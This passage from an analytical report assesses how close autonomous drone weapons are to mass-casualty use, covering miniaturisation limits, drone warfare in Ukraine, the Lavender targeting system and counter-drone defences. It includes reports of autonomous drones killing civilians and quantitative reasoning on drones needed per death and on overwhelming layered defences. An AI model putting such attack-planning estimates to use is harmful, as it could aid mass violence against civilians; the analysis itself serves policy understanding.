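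In 2026 the same laboratory built a 1.29-gram robot that carries its own sensors and processor, which together weigh less than a quarter of a gram (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026, *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot via Integrated Onboard Sensing*). It hovered for ten seconds without an outside computer, staying within a few centimetres of its intended position. It also dodged obstacles and landed on a sunflower in flights of 15 to 30 seconds, but for those a desktop computer did the calculations and a person steered with a joystick. Every flight used an external power source.

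Hsiao and colleagues estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams to their robot, about as much as it weighs now. Its artificial muscles use about 2 watts. A gram of battery that stores as much energy per gram as the Mini 5 Pro's could power them for about eight minutes. But the heavier robot would need more power, part of the added mass would be electronics, and very small batteries store much less energy per gram, so a minute or two seems more realistic. The team still expects fully autonomous flight at this scale "in the near future".

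Other groups have left out the battery. *Untethered subcentimeter flying robots*, by Sui, Yue and colleagues, describes a 21-milligram machine that flies in an alternating magnetic field. ZME Science calls it the smallest untethered flyer ever built, but it cannot leave the field. *Habitat‐Specific Design Strategies for Untethered Soft Robots* reviews machines powered by radio waves, by light three times as strong as sunlight and, in the case of the 4.21-gram CoulombFly, by ordinary sunlight. *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system achieves sustained self-stabilizing and altitude-controlled flight* reports that a machine weighing less than a gram flew without a cable, steadied itself and controlled its height. This is progress, but such a machine is still a long way from being able to cross a street and recognise somebody.

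| Machine | Mass | Flight time | Carries its own power? | Carries its own computing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 5 Pro | 250 g | Up to 36 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Flapping-rotor flyer | 27.8 g | Under 2.5 minutes (calculated) | Yes | Basic flight control |
| MIT robot, 2026 | 1.29 g | 10 seconds, or 30 with an outside computer | No | Yes, in the shorter flights |
| MIT robot, 2025 | Under 1 g | 17 minutes | No | No |
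| Magnetic flyer | 0.021 g | As long as it stays in the magnetic field | No | No |

### Computing, and a million weapons in a container

Russell's best-known claim about miniaturisation concerned computing more than energy. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), he wrote that a fully autonomous drone then had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry its processor and power supply. He argued that special-purpose, low-power chips could shrink such weapons to a few centimetres across, small enough for a million to fit in a standard shipping container.

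Russell was largely right about computing, the limit that has changed fastest. In 2018 Turchin thought drones would need something like a self-driving car's autopilot, which then weighed kilograms and used about 500 watts. The Mini 5 Pro, about 38 centimetres across at its widest, can follow a moving subject at 15 metres per second and detect obstacles in every direction on roughly 32 watts, including the motors. Following a subject the user has picked is much easier than finding one unaided. But Russell's figure of 50 centimetres was already too large for simpler kinds of autonomy, because Hsiao and colleagues cite an 18-gram quadcopter from 2021 that did all its sensing and computing on board.

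Heavier computing still takes a large share of a small machine's power. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza mention a small computer that draws just under 10 watts, which adds little to the 130 watts a research drone needs to hover. The same computer would cut the Mini 5 Pro's longest flight from 36 minutes to about 28, even if it weighed nothing, and would nearly double the power the 27.8-gram flyer needs. The processor on the 1.29-gram robot has spare capacity, and Hsiao and colleagues think it could also plan routes once or twice a second. So far it has only kept the robot steady and on course.

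A large shipping container holds about 67 cubic metres and 27 tonnes, so it could carry a million drones if each fit in a four-centimetre cube and weighed no more than 27 grams. Today a drone that light flies for a few minutes and covers a kilometre or two, so the container would have to be very close to the victims, and better chips alone would not change that.

Maas and colleagues took nearly the opposite view from Russell. They thought micro-drones were unlikely to do much more than reconnaissance because of limits including power, range and processing. The record up to 2026 supports them for machines weighing about a gram, and a robot that needs a cable can't even do useful reconnaissance. Their point about processing has weakened as chips have improved.

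Both views leave open what somewhat larger drones could do. A million drones the size of a folded Mini 5 Pro would fill about fifteen containers instead of one, which would hardly stop a state that could make a million of them. A mass attack would therefore not depend on the insect-sized drones of fiction, which are the least plausible version of the weapon.

### Distance and weather

The Mini 5 Pro can fly 21 kilometres in still air at a steady 11 metres per second, but about 11 kilometres against a headwind of 5 metres per second. DJI rates the drone for winds of up to 12 metres per second and temperatures from −10 to 40 °C. The same wind would affect a lighter, slower drone more. Range improves slowly because it depends on energy and weight. Fixed-wing drones could fly farther because they need far less power than rotor drones, but they cannot hover to look around.

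An attack over a longer distance needs a larger vehicle to carry the drones close to their targets. Turchin calculated that a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes, which only large cargo ships could deliver. He also guessed that drones recharging from sunlight might travel ten kilometres a day, so crossing a continent would take years. Smaller attacks could use existing ships, lorries and aircraft, but better technology would do little to help an attacker prepare the launch sites in secret.

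### Recognising the right person

Developers usually test recognition software on images much like the ones it learned from. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the standard method, in which a developer splits one dataset at random, trains the software on one part and tests it on the other. Both parts then come from the same cameras, places and seasons, so a score of 99 percent may reveal little about how well the software would work on a street in another country in winter.

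Conditions also change after the test. Colijn and Podar give the example of an army that changes its uniforms during a long war, so that the software's criteria for recognizing a soldier go out of date. Their short advocacy paper includes no experiments, but the problem is well known throughout machine learning. An attack would make it worse, because people who know that machines are hunting them will cover their faces, swap coats and stay indoors, and ordinary test images don't include people who are trying to defeat the software.

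Poor light also makes it harder for drones to avoid obstacles and recognize people. The Mini 5 Pro's side and rear cameras need more than 1 lux to detect obstacles. A street lamp provides several times that, but a full moon provides only about a quarter of it. Smaller drones shake more, and their smaller lenses gather less light. Heat-sensing cameras can find people in the dark but are much worse at identifying them. The viewing angle can also be a problem, because a drone overhead may capture mostly hats and hair, while the photograph it has to match shows a face from the front.

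Finding a person is therefore far easier than finding a particular person, so weak recognition software would reduce a weapon's selectivity much more than its lethality. An attacker who did not care whom the drones killed could ignore most of these problems, but the weapon would not be precise.

Recognition software has improved quickly on clear images, and training it on more varied data makes it less fragile. Its rate of improvement against disguise, darkness and unfamiliar places together is less clear, and good results from the developers' own tests would not settle the question.

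### When every copy makes the same mistake

A thousand drones with identical software will tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas soldiers make different mistakes from one another. Drones that never exchange messages cannot pass errors to one another by radio, but they still share any flaw in their software.

If five systems each misidentify one person in ten, and their errors are independent, all five would be wrong about the same face only once in 100,000 cases. Five copies of one system, seeing that face in the same light, could all be wrong once in ten, so the extra copies would add almost no protection.

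The effect is larger across a fleet. Let N drones each have a probability p of choosing the wrong person, and let r be the correlation between any two drones' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The average number of errors is Np whatever the correlation, but the variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, is:

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

An attack with 10,000 drones and a 5 percent error rate would average 500 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 22, so the total will nearly always be close to 500. If the correlation between the drones' errors is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 690. Many attacks would then have few errors, and some would have thousands.

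An attacker could not rely on the average error rate from a test, because drones with the same recognition system could all make the same error at once. They might all fail to recognize their targets in fog, or all attack people wearing a harmless kind of coat. Using several different recognition systems would reduce this risk, but systems trained on similar data can still make the same errors. There is little public evidence about how strongly such errors would correlate in practice.

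### Navigation and communication

Satellite navigation signals are very faint at ground level, so a modest transmitter can drown them out. A drone that loses them can estimate its position by tracking its own movement, but small errors accumulate. The 1.29-gram robot drifted by around half a centimetre per second. At that rate it would be about six metres off course after twenty minutes. A drone that flew higher and faster would probably do worse, because a camera captures less detail of the ground from higher up.

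A drone can correct the drift if it recognises landmarks or compares the ground with a stored map. This can work very well over a well-lit surface with visible patterns. DJI says the Mini 5 Pro holds its position to within 0.3 metres horizontally using its cameras and 0.5 metres using satellite positioning. Crossing a city is harder than hovering over one spot, and cameras can pick out few features over open water, fresh snow or dark fields. The technology is improving fairly fast because cameras are cheap, chips are getting better and armies have strong reasons to want it.

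Radio links between drones are also fragile. In tests without deliberate jamming, DJI gives the Mini 5 Pro's link a maximum range of 20 kilometres in open country under American rules, 1.5 to 4 kilometres in a city with strong interference, and at most 700 metres when buildings are in the way.

Drones can work without any communication link, but less efficiently. If a thousand drones each searched one of a thousand city blocks chosen at random, about 370 blocks would go unsearched while others would be searched more than once. Fixed instructions before take-off would prevent this duplication, but the drones could not adjust when people moved. Light signals and very short-range radio are harder to jam, but they limit how far apart the drones can be.

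### Reliability

If a drone flight depends on seven things going right, each works 90 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, the flight succeeds about 48 percent of the time. An attacker could compensate by launching more drones, as long as most failures are harmless to the attacker and do not all happen at once.

A large stockpile would also age. Turchin notes that smartphones can run for years, but that drones are fragile because they have moving parts. Batteries lose capacity in storage, and recognition software goes out of date as streets, clothes and uniforms change. Ordinary quality control can steadily improve the hardware. A full rehearsal would be harder, because nobody could fly a million drones together without being noticed. Small trials would reveal broken motors but could easily miss an error that affects every drone only in a particular city on a particular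 day.

### Signs that the limits are giving way

| Limit | Position in 2026 | Pace of change | A sign that it is giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight energy | About half an hour at 250 g; a couple of minutes below 100 g | Slow | A drone under 50 g flies for half an hour on its own battery |
| Range and weather | About 20 km in still air at 250 g; much less into a wind | Slow | Small civilian drones keep to a timetable through winter storms |
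| On-board computing | A 250 g drone can follow a chosen subject; a 1 g robot can steady itself | Fast | A robot under 10 g recognises objects and plans its own route |
| Recognition | Good in familiar conditions, unreliable against disguise and darkness | Fast on clear images, uncertain elsewhere | Independent testers find few errors in new places, at night, with people trying to hide |
| Correlated errors | Identical copies can fail together | Little public evidence | Developers correctly predict a fleet's error rate before it enters a new setting |
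| Navigation without satellites | Works over lit, patterned ground | Fairly fast | Cheap drones cross unfamiliar cities and open water without satellite signals |
| Coordination under jamming | Radio links are short and fragile in cities | Uncertain | Large groups divide up a search while testers jam their links |
| Reliability | Nobody has tested a very large autonomous fleet in realistic conditions | Steady for hardware, slow for whole fleets | Thousands of drones work after years in storage, without individual checks |
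| Long-distance delivery | Small drones need a ship, lorry or aircraft to bring them close | Slow | Small drones travel hundreds of kilometres without a carrier |

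## How close are the weapons in use today?

The first widely reported claim that an autonomous weapon had hunted people came from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the UN-recognised government, which Turkey armed and advised, began an offensive against the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo on the country, wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers.

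The panel attributed these attacks to either conventional armed drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but in this passage it did not report that a Kargu-2 had actually chosen a target by itself, or that one had killed anybody. Elsewhere, it listed the drone as a Turkish breach of the embargo.

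Newspapers were less careful, though The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* did point out that the panel had given no details of any deaths. According to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, the remains of a Kargu-2 had been found in Libya. Wreckage proves that the drone was there, but not who or what picked its target. The manufacturer, STM, has described the Kargu-2 as using machine learning to select and engage targets, a claim it had a commercial reason to make. After the UN report, it had a diplomatic reason to deny that the drone could strike autonomously, and it did so, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

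There is better evidence for Israel's use of a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021, but people appear to have stayed in command of it. *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021) reports that the drones communicated with one another to locate targets and direct airstrikes, so other weapons did at least some of the killing. ForkLog's *Israel deploys the world's first AI-guided drone swarm in real combat*, which relies on New Scientist, describes a human giving the swarm its commands. The Modern War Institute called it a true swarm because the drones made decisions collectively, but acknowledged that little is known about the event. Daily Alert credits the Israeli unit with more than 30 missions against dozens of targets, but the date it gives for the first use, 6 May, is probably wrong because the fighting began four days later. The main source for all these accounts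 is the Israeli military, which had an interest in promoting its new unit.

### How many drones countries are making

Far more evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies depend on first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot flies the drone into its target while watching video from its camera. In January 2026 Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council said that more than 160 companies could make over 8 million FPV drones a year, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). Actual output may be lower. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expected output of 8 to 9 million in 2026. Unnamed analysts in TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026) estimated output of all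 kinds of drones at about 4 million in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026.

Official growth figures don't show how many drones Ukraine makes. In October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said its purchasing agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, but Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026* (2026) gives no totals. If all production had grown that much from 4 million, Ukraine would be making nearly 15 million a year, far above the other estimates. The agency probably buys only part of what the army uses. Ukrainian officials also have a reason to give large numbers, because they are asking allies to pay for more factories.

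Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, about 3 million more than in 2025, according to Ukrainian military figures in Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026). TechRadar attributes a much lower estimate, 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, to Ukrainian intelligence. The two figures may count different types of drone, and both are Ukrainian estimates of an enemy's output.

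Russia's recruitment plans also suggest that its drones still need many operators. It intended to expand its drone force from 101,000 to 165,500 people during 2026, a rise of 64 percent, while drone production grew by about three-quarters.

The United States started later and has bought far fewer. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but had fielded only hundreds by then, according to press reports. Its successor, Drone Dominance, concentrates on small attack drones. A plan published in December 2025 called for 30,000 drones in the first round of purchases and 150,000 in the last. UA.News reports one order under the programme, for another 1,320 FPV drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones. Separately, the US Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year in November 2025, when it told Reuters that it wanted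 at least a million within two to three years.

China has the world's largest civilian drone industry, but much less is known about its military orders. Trade publications reported in late 2024 that a state-owned arms company had disclosed an order for nearly a million small attack drones, due by 2026. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a trial in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. If that worked in battle, it would be a large step towards the ratio of drones to people that Stuart Russell fears. The trial is weak evidence that it would work, though, because there was no enemy and state television has little reason to broadcast a failure.

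| Country | Planned or ordered | Made or delivered | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026 | About 4 million drones of all kinds in 2025 | Officials want allies to fund production |
| Russia | Over 7 million FPV drones in 2026 | About 4 million in 2025, on the same figures | The figures come from Ukraine |
| United States | 30,000 in the first round of Drone Dominance | Hundreds under Replicator by August 2025 | Targets keep changing |
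| China | Nearly 1 million attack drones by 2026 | No reliable figure | One company's disclosure |

### How many casualties drones cause

Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. In January 2026 the intelligence service of Latvia, which backs Ukraine, estimated that drones caused 70 to 80 percent of the deaths and injuries on both sides, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded in September 2026, 32,739 of them (71 percent) by drones.

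Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge that Ukraine has achieved a drone advantage* (2026) claims a higher share, with drones causing 96 percent of Russian casualties in March. The ministry counted almost 34,000 drone casualties that month. If both shares were right, all other weapons would have caused about nine times as many casualties in September as in March. More likely, the March share was calculated from a narrower total.

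Ukraine records each hit on video and has a defence agency verify it, which makes it harder to invent hits. But units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as possible. A video may also not show whether a soldier died, recovered or had already been hit by another drone. Fakti.bg's *Ukrainian Unmanned Systems Forces Report Record Losses to Russia* warns that the published figures include no independent confirmation.

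### What terminal guidance adds

Nearly all these drones had a human pilot, and the most common use of AI is terminal guidance towards a target the pilot has chosen. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reported that terminal guidance raised the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. With terminal guidance, attackers could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026).

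CSIS based its figures on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Manufacturers want to sell the software, and soldiers may remember its successes better than its failures, so the true gain could be smaller. Ukraine's drone branch hit 188,145 targets in 435,700 strike missions in the autumn of 2026, a rate of 43 percent. That lies between the two ranges, as one would expect when only some drones have guidance, although the count also includes missions by bombers that return to base.

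*Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a more controlled test that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts. Three attempts are too few to measure reliability, since a drone that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The ministry also said that AI-guided hits had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not give the starting number.

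The baseline was probably low. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features, about one for every 200 drones it made, and these mostly assisted a human pilot. The test involved vehicles, which are much easier to recognise than a particular person.

### Drones that look for their own targets

The same CSIS report found no weapon in Ukraine that could find, select and attack targets entirely by itself. Accounts from 2026 suggest that this finding is out of date, but they differ on how much of the decision-making was automated.

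The best-documented case is a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, operators sent the drone towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, then chose a target there. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. It therefore lacked accuracy. People made the decision to attack a petrol station in a city, which raises the question of discrimination between military and civilian targets.

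Investigators found no antennas for remote control on similar drones, and data on an onboard computer listed the kinds of object that the software was to attack. The data are stronger evidence than the missing antennas, because a drone on a fixed route doesn't need those antennas either. Most of the evidence reached the newspaper through Ukrainian officials and experts, but the American manufacturer of the computer confirmed what the hardware was.

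It is harder to judge how common such drones have become. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on defence technology, said in July that both sides were in the early stages of testing self-targeting systems in combat, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya", utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. By October he was reporting dozens of autonomous Molniya drones, a cheap Russian type, around Zaporizhzhia every day, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. His count may include drones that navigate by themselves but do not select their own targets. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, also believes that Russia uses AI-equipped Molniyas, but he says automatic target recognition still makes many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

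Accounts of Ukraine's Hornet drone differ on whether AI or people choose its targets. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), an analyst at the defence publisher Janes describes Ukraine launching hundreds of Hornets towards an area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them. A Ukrainian drone specialist told Business Insider that the Hornet stays in contact with an operator by satellite and uses its software to keep following a target when the link drops. In that account, which Dnes.bg repeats in *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, people still mostly choose the targets. Both accounts could be true if crews use the drone differently on different missions.

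Public reports name at least four types of drone that may choose their own targets: Russia's V2U and modified versions of its Molniya and Geran, and Ukraine's Hornet. Ukraine says it uses more than 70 models of AI system, but that figure covers a much wider range of technology. The reported targets are mostly vehicles, fuel tanks and other objects. Kot reports in *Такого нападу на Україну ще ніколи не було* that in an earlier case Ukrainian AI killed Russian soldiers by itself, but gives no evidence.

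Swarms are also small. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used swarm software more than 100 times, usually with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight. With the software, three people could run a mission that would otherwise have needed nine. Dagens repeats a Russian blogger's claim that Ukraine once used 300 to 400 drones at the same time, but nothing in his account suggests that the drones coordinated.

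### How many drones and people each casualty takes

Ukraine's figures for the autumn of 2026 allow a rough test of the assumption that one drone means one death. According to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026), Ukraine's drone branch killed or wounded 50,289 Russian soldiers between September and November. Dividing its strike missions by these casualties gives:

435,700 / 50,289 ≈ 8.7 missions per casualty

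This is too high, because most of the missions that hit something hit equipment or positions. If missions against people succeeded as often as the rest, the number of missions per hit is a better guide:

435,700 / 188,145 ≈ 2.3 missions per hit

The branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, said each casualty cost $1,050 on average. A basic FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, so his figure fits the lower estimate better. The hit rate is not unique to his units. In 24 Канал's *Росія планує виробити понад 7 мільйонів FPV-дронів у 2026 році* (2026), the head of Ukraine's armed forces reports nearly 357,000 drone missions and 160,700 confirmed targets in April, or 2.2 missions per target.

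Many casualties survive. President Zelensky said in March 2026 that 62 percent of Russian casualties were deaths, while a source in his office put the share at about 35 percent until 2025. Kyiv Independent's *Why more Russians are reportedly dying in Ukraine than ever before* (2026) could not verify either number. Together they give a wide range:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strike missions per casualty | 2.3 | 8.7 |
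| Share of casualties who die | 62% | 35% |
| Strike missions per death | About 4 | About 25 |

The number of missions can exceed the number of drones, because bomber drones can return and fly again. Counting every drone made gives a worse ratio. If Ukraine made 5 to 6 million drones in 2026, it made roughly 15 to 20 for each of the 320,000 Russian soldiers it says its drones killed or badly wounded by early December. The production total includes drones for reconnaissance and for attacking equipment, as well as those that crashed, failed or stayed in storage. A planner building a stockpile would need to allow for some of that waste.

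Anthony Aguirre suggests that one shipping container could hold enough drones to kill 100,000 people. That estimate therefore looks too high if he means one drone per victim. At the Ukrainian rates, 100,000 drones would kill between 4,000 and 25,000 soldiers. Civilians without warning would be easier to hit than soldiers with trenches, nets and jammers, and one explosion in a crowd could kill several people. But most of the Ukrainian drones had human pilots, who are still better than software at finding people who hide. Even with the 75 percent hit rate that CSIS's interviewees described and Zelensky's figure for the share of deaths, each death would take about two drones.

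In the spring of 2026, Brovdi put his branch at 2.5 percent of Ukraine's armed forces, according to Інше ТВ's *Пʼятий місяць армія РФ воює в мінус* (2026). Zelensky had said a year earlier that the armed forces numbered 880,000, which would give the branch about 22,000 members. On those figures, each member accounted for an average of 2.3 casualties in three months, or one about every 40 days. At most 1.4 of those 2.3 casualties were deaths.

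In Rwanda, each participant killed four or five people in about 100 days, and the airmen who bombed Tokyo killed nearly 30 each in one night. The comparison understates what the drone crews did, because they were killing armed soldiers and also hit 138,000 other targets. But it shows that killing many people with today's drones still takes many people. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them* (2026) quotes Brovdi telling the Economist that "a whole machine must work" behind every pilot who makes a kill. Much of the work is still finding people, and his crews flew about three reconnaissance missions for every five strike missions.

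Drones have made killing far safer for the people who do it. Brovdi reported 82 deaths in his branch that autumn, one for every 613 Russian casualties. If both numbers are right, they support Aguirre's point that such weapons remove the physical danger that usually restrains a killer.

More drones have not brought proportionally more casualties either. Ukraine hit about two and a half times as many targets in October 2026 as in January, but Russian casualties from drones were on pace to rise only about 17 percent. *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026) reports 29,572 in January and 27,829 in the first 25 days of October. Russian infantry now attack in groups of a few people and spend more time hidden, and Ukrainian crews also have other targets to hit. An attacker who surprised a city might not face this problem on the first day, but probably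 would soon afterwards.

### Software that chooses whom to kill

Drone crews in Ukraine usually attack whoever they find near the front, without knowing their names. In other wars, software has produced the names of people for others to kill. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. He based the account on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

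According to them, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents and scored how closely each person resembled known militants. It marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. Officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving the bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently.

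If the officers' account is right, the software removed a limit on how quickly people could be selected as targets. Intelligence staff would need years to compile 37,000 files by hand. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. An error rate of 10 percent would put about 3,700 people on the list by mistake, and a 20-second check would catch few of them.

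Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because it applied no force. A person approved each attack, and a crew dropped the bomb. Officers told Abraham that the army often bombed suspects at home, and that early in the war it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. The software picked an individual, but the bomb killed everyone in the building. A drone that could enter and kill only the named person would make the attack more selective, but it could also remove one of the few reasons an army has to limit the number of people on its list.

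### Which parts of the hypothetical weapon exist

Several parts of such a weapon already exist together. Two countries make small attack drones by the million, and these drones kill or wound tens of thousands of soldiers a month. Cheap software can guide some of them through the last stretch of an attack. A few types seem able to search a small area for an object and attack it, but with many errors.

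Other parts exist only in separate systems. Software can list tens of thousands of people by name, but it passes the list to human crews. Swarms of a few drones can divide up a task in battle, but one person has supervised groups of hundreds only in trials. Drones that can reach another city are much bigger than those that can chase one person through a doorway.

There is no public record of an autonomous drone finding a particular person in a crowd and killing only that person, let alone of thousands doing so at once. There is also no public record of a small team running a large attack from launch to finish. The drone war in Ukraine still requires tens of thousands of people on each side to run, and their targets are on average only 3.55 kilometres away, according to UNIAN. An attack on distant cities would have to work without most of those people and get past any defences.

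## Could defences stop a mass attack?

Ukraine stops most of the long-range drones Russia launches at it. These are mainly versions of the Shahed, an Iranian design with a wingspan of about 2.5 metres that flies to a chosen location and explodes. In October 2026 Ukraine brought down 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds, or 75 percent, according to military figures in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). The Shahed is much bigger than a drone designed to hunt one person, and it usually has to cross a long stretch of defended territory. Ukraine faces hundreds of drones a day, while the hypothetical attack would involve hundreds of thousands at once.

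### Jamming

A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out a drone's link to its operator or its satellite navigation. The drone may then turn back, land or continue along a stored route, as *Nowa broń dosłownie usmaży drony. Testują mikrofalową tarczę* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, explains. Each use costs little more than the electricity. But jamming works only against drones that use a radio link, as Norsk Luftvern's *Soft Kill* (2026) points out. Many drones in Ukraine now trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot instead, and an autonomous weapon needs no control link.

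Jammers could still disrupt an autonomous attack by blocking satellite navigation or the links between drones in a swarm. Kallenborn adds that defenders might feed a swarm false data or exploit its decision-making software to lure it into a bad position. Drones that never communicate would avoid some of these problems but would still be vulnerable to bullets, nets and walls, which work the same way whether a person or a computer is steering.

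### Guns, interceptor drones and lasers

Germany paid €168 million for 300,000 rounds for the Gepard, an armoured anti-aircraft gun that Ukraine uses against drones. That is €560 a round, according to Delo.ua's *Реактивні "Шахеди" змінюють ціну захисту* (2026), and shooting down one drone can take many rounds. Guns have a short range, fire at one target at a time and need reloading, so a large group of drones can overwhelm them.

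Interceptor drones chase an attacking drone and ram it or explode beside it. They went from prototype to mass production within months in 2025, and the cheapest cost about $1,000, according to The Independent's *Ukraine is leveraging its powerful*. By early 2026 they were destroying a third of the Russian aerial targets that Ukraine brought down, and in February they destroyed more than 70 percent of the Shahed drones brought down over Kyiv.

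Those figures come from Ukrainian commanders quoted in Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). The article also reports President Zelensky's claim that interceptors succeed more than 60 percent of the time. In February, however, interceptors flew about 6,300 missions and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, or one for every 4.2 missions. Both figures could be right if many interceptors never got close enough to attack.

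Interceptors also need good radar and skilled pilots. A Ukrainian commander told Military Times that his pilots mostly fly by hand because the AI features sometimes "just aren't working". Defenders therefore still face a shortage of pilots, a limit that autonomy would remove for the attacker.

Russia has adapted its drones to beat the interceptors. It has fitted some with infrared lights to blind the pilots' cameras, and about a third of the drones in its mass attacks are foam and plywood decoys. Its most effective change has been to make some drones faster. Interceptor crews told the BBC that some Shaheds had become too fast for them, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). In October Ukraine stopped 89 percent of ordinary Shaheds but only 66 percent of the jet-powered ones.

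Lasers heat a drone until part of it burns or breaks. Britain's defence ministry says a shot from its DragonFire laser costs about £10, although the laser itself is expensive. A laser needs a clear line of sight, fog and smoke weaken its beam, and it must stay on one drone long enough to damage it before moving to the next. *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026) describes such weapons as a possible cheaper defence after decades of hype. There is little public evidence that lasers can stop a large group of drones.

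### High-power microwaves

A microwave weapon can disable many drones at once. Very short, intense pulses enter a drone through antennas, wiring and gaps in the casing, causing surges of current that can destroy the flight controller or the electronics that drive the motors. The weapon works on autonomous drones and on those with fibre-optic cables, though metal shielding can give some protection.

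The British government said its army used a radio-wave weapon in April 2025 to bring down several drones at once (Ruitenberg, 2025, *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*). It estimated the cost at 10 pence a shot, excluding the weapon itself. That August the American company Epirus said it had disabled 49 drones in less than a second. An Epirus executive said the number was only 49 because that was all the company had bought (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Industry Reps*). In November 2026 the Turkish company Aselsan reported a similar result with 51 drones that jamming could not stop (Morales, 2026, *Defense firm's EMP 'Dragon' weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously*).

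Governments and manufacturers reported all of these results, and they had reasons to publicise their successes. *Армия США показала микроволновое орудие ThinKom против дронов*, in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, noted that an Epirus video showed the company's weapon stopping fibre-optic drones only one at a time. The tests also do not show how the weapons would perform against thousands of drones arriving from several directions.

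Their range is also short. An Indian government weapon disabled small commercial quadcopters up to a kilometre away, and its developers hoped to reach five kilometres by the end of 2026, according to Indian Defense News' *DRDO's Microwave Weapon Targets Drone Swarms At One-Kilometre Range, Eyes Five-Kilometre Extension* (2026). Few such weapons exist. In October 2026 BAE Systems had one prototype and Epirus had three operating in the US military's Middle East command, according to Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Unveils Prototype High Power Microwave System For Killing Drone Swarms*.

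### Layers and limited stocks

Because each defence has weaknesses, military planners combine them. Stacie Pettyjohn of the think tank CNAS told Breaking Defense that other weapons should "thin the herd" before microwaves act as the last line of defence. If N drones attack and each of L independent layers stops a fraction p of those that reach it, the number that get through is:

N(1 − p)^L

If 10,000 drones attack and each of three layers of defence stops 75 percent of the drones that reach it, about 156 get through. A fourth such layer would cut that to about 39.

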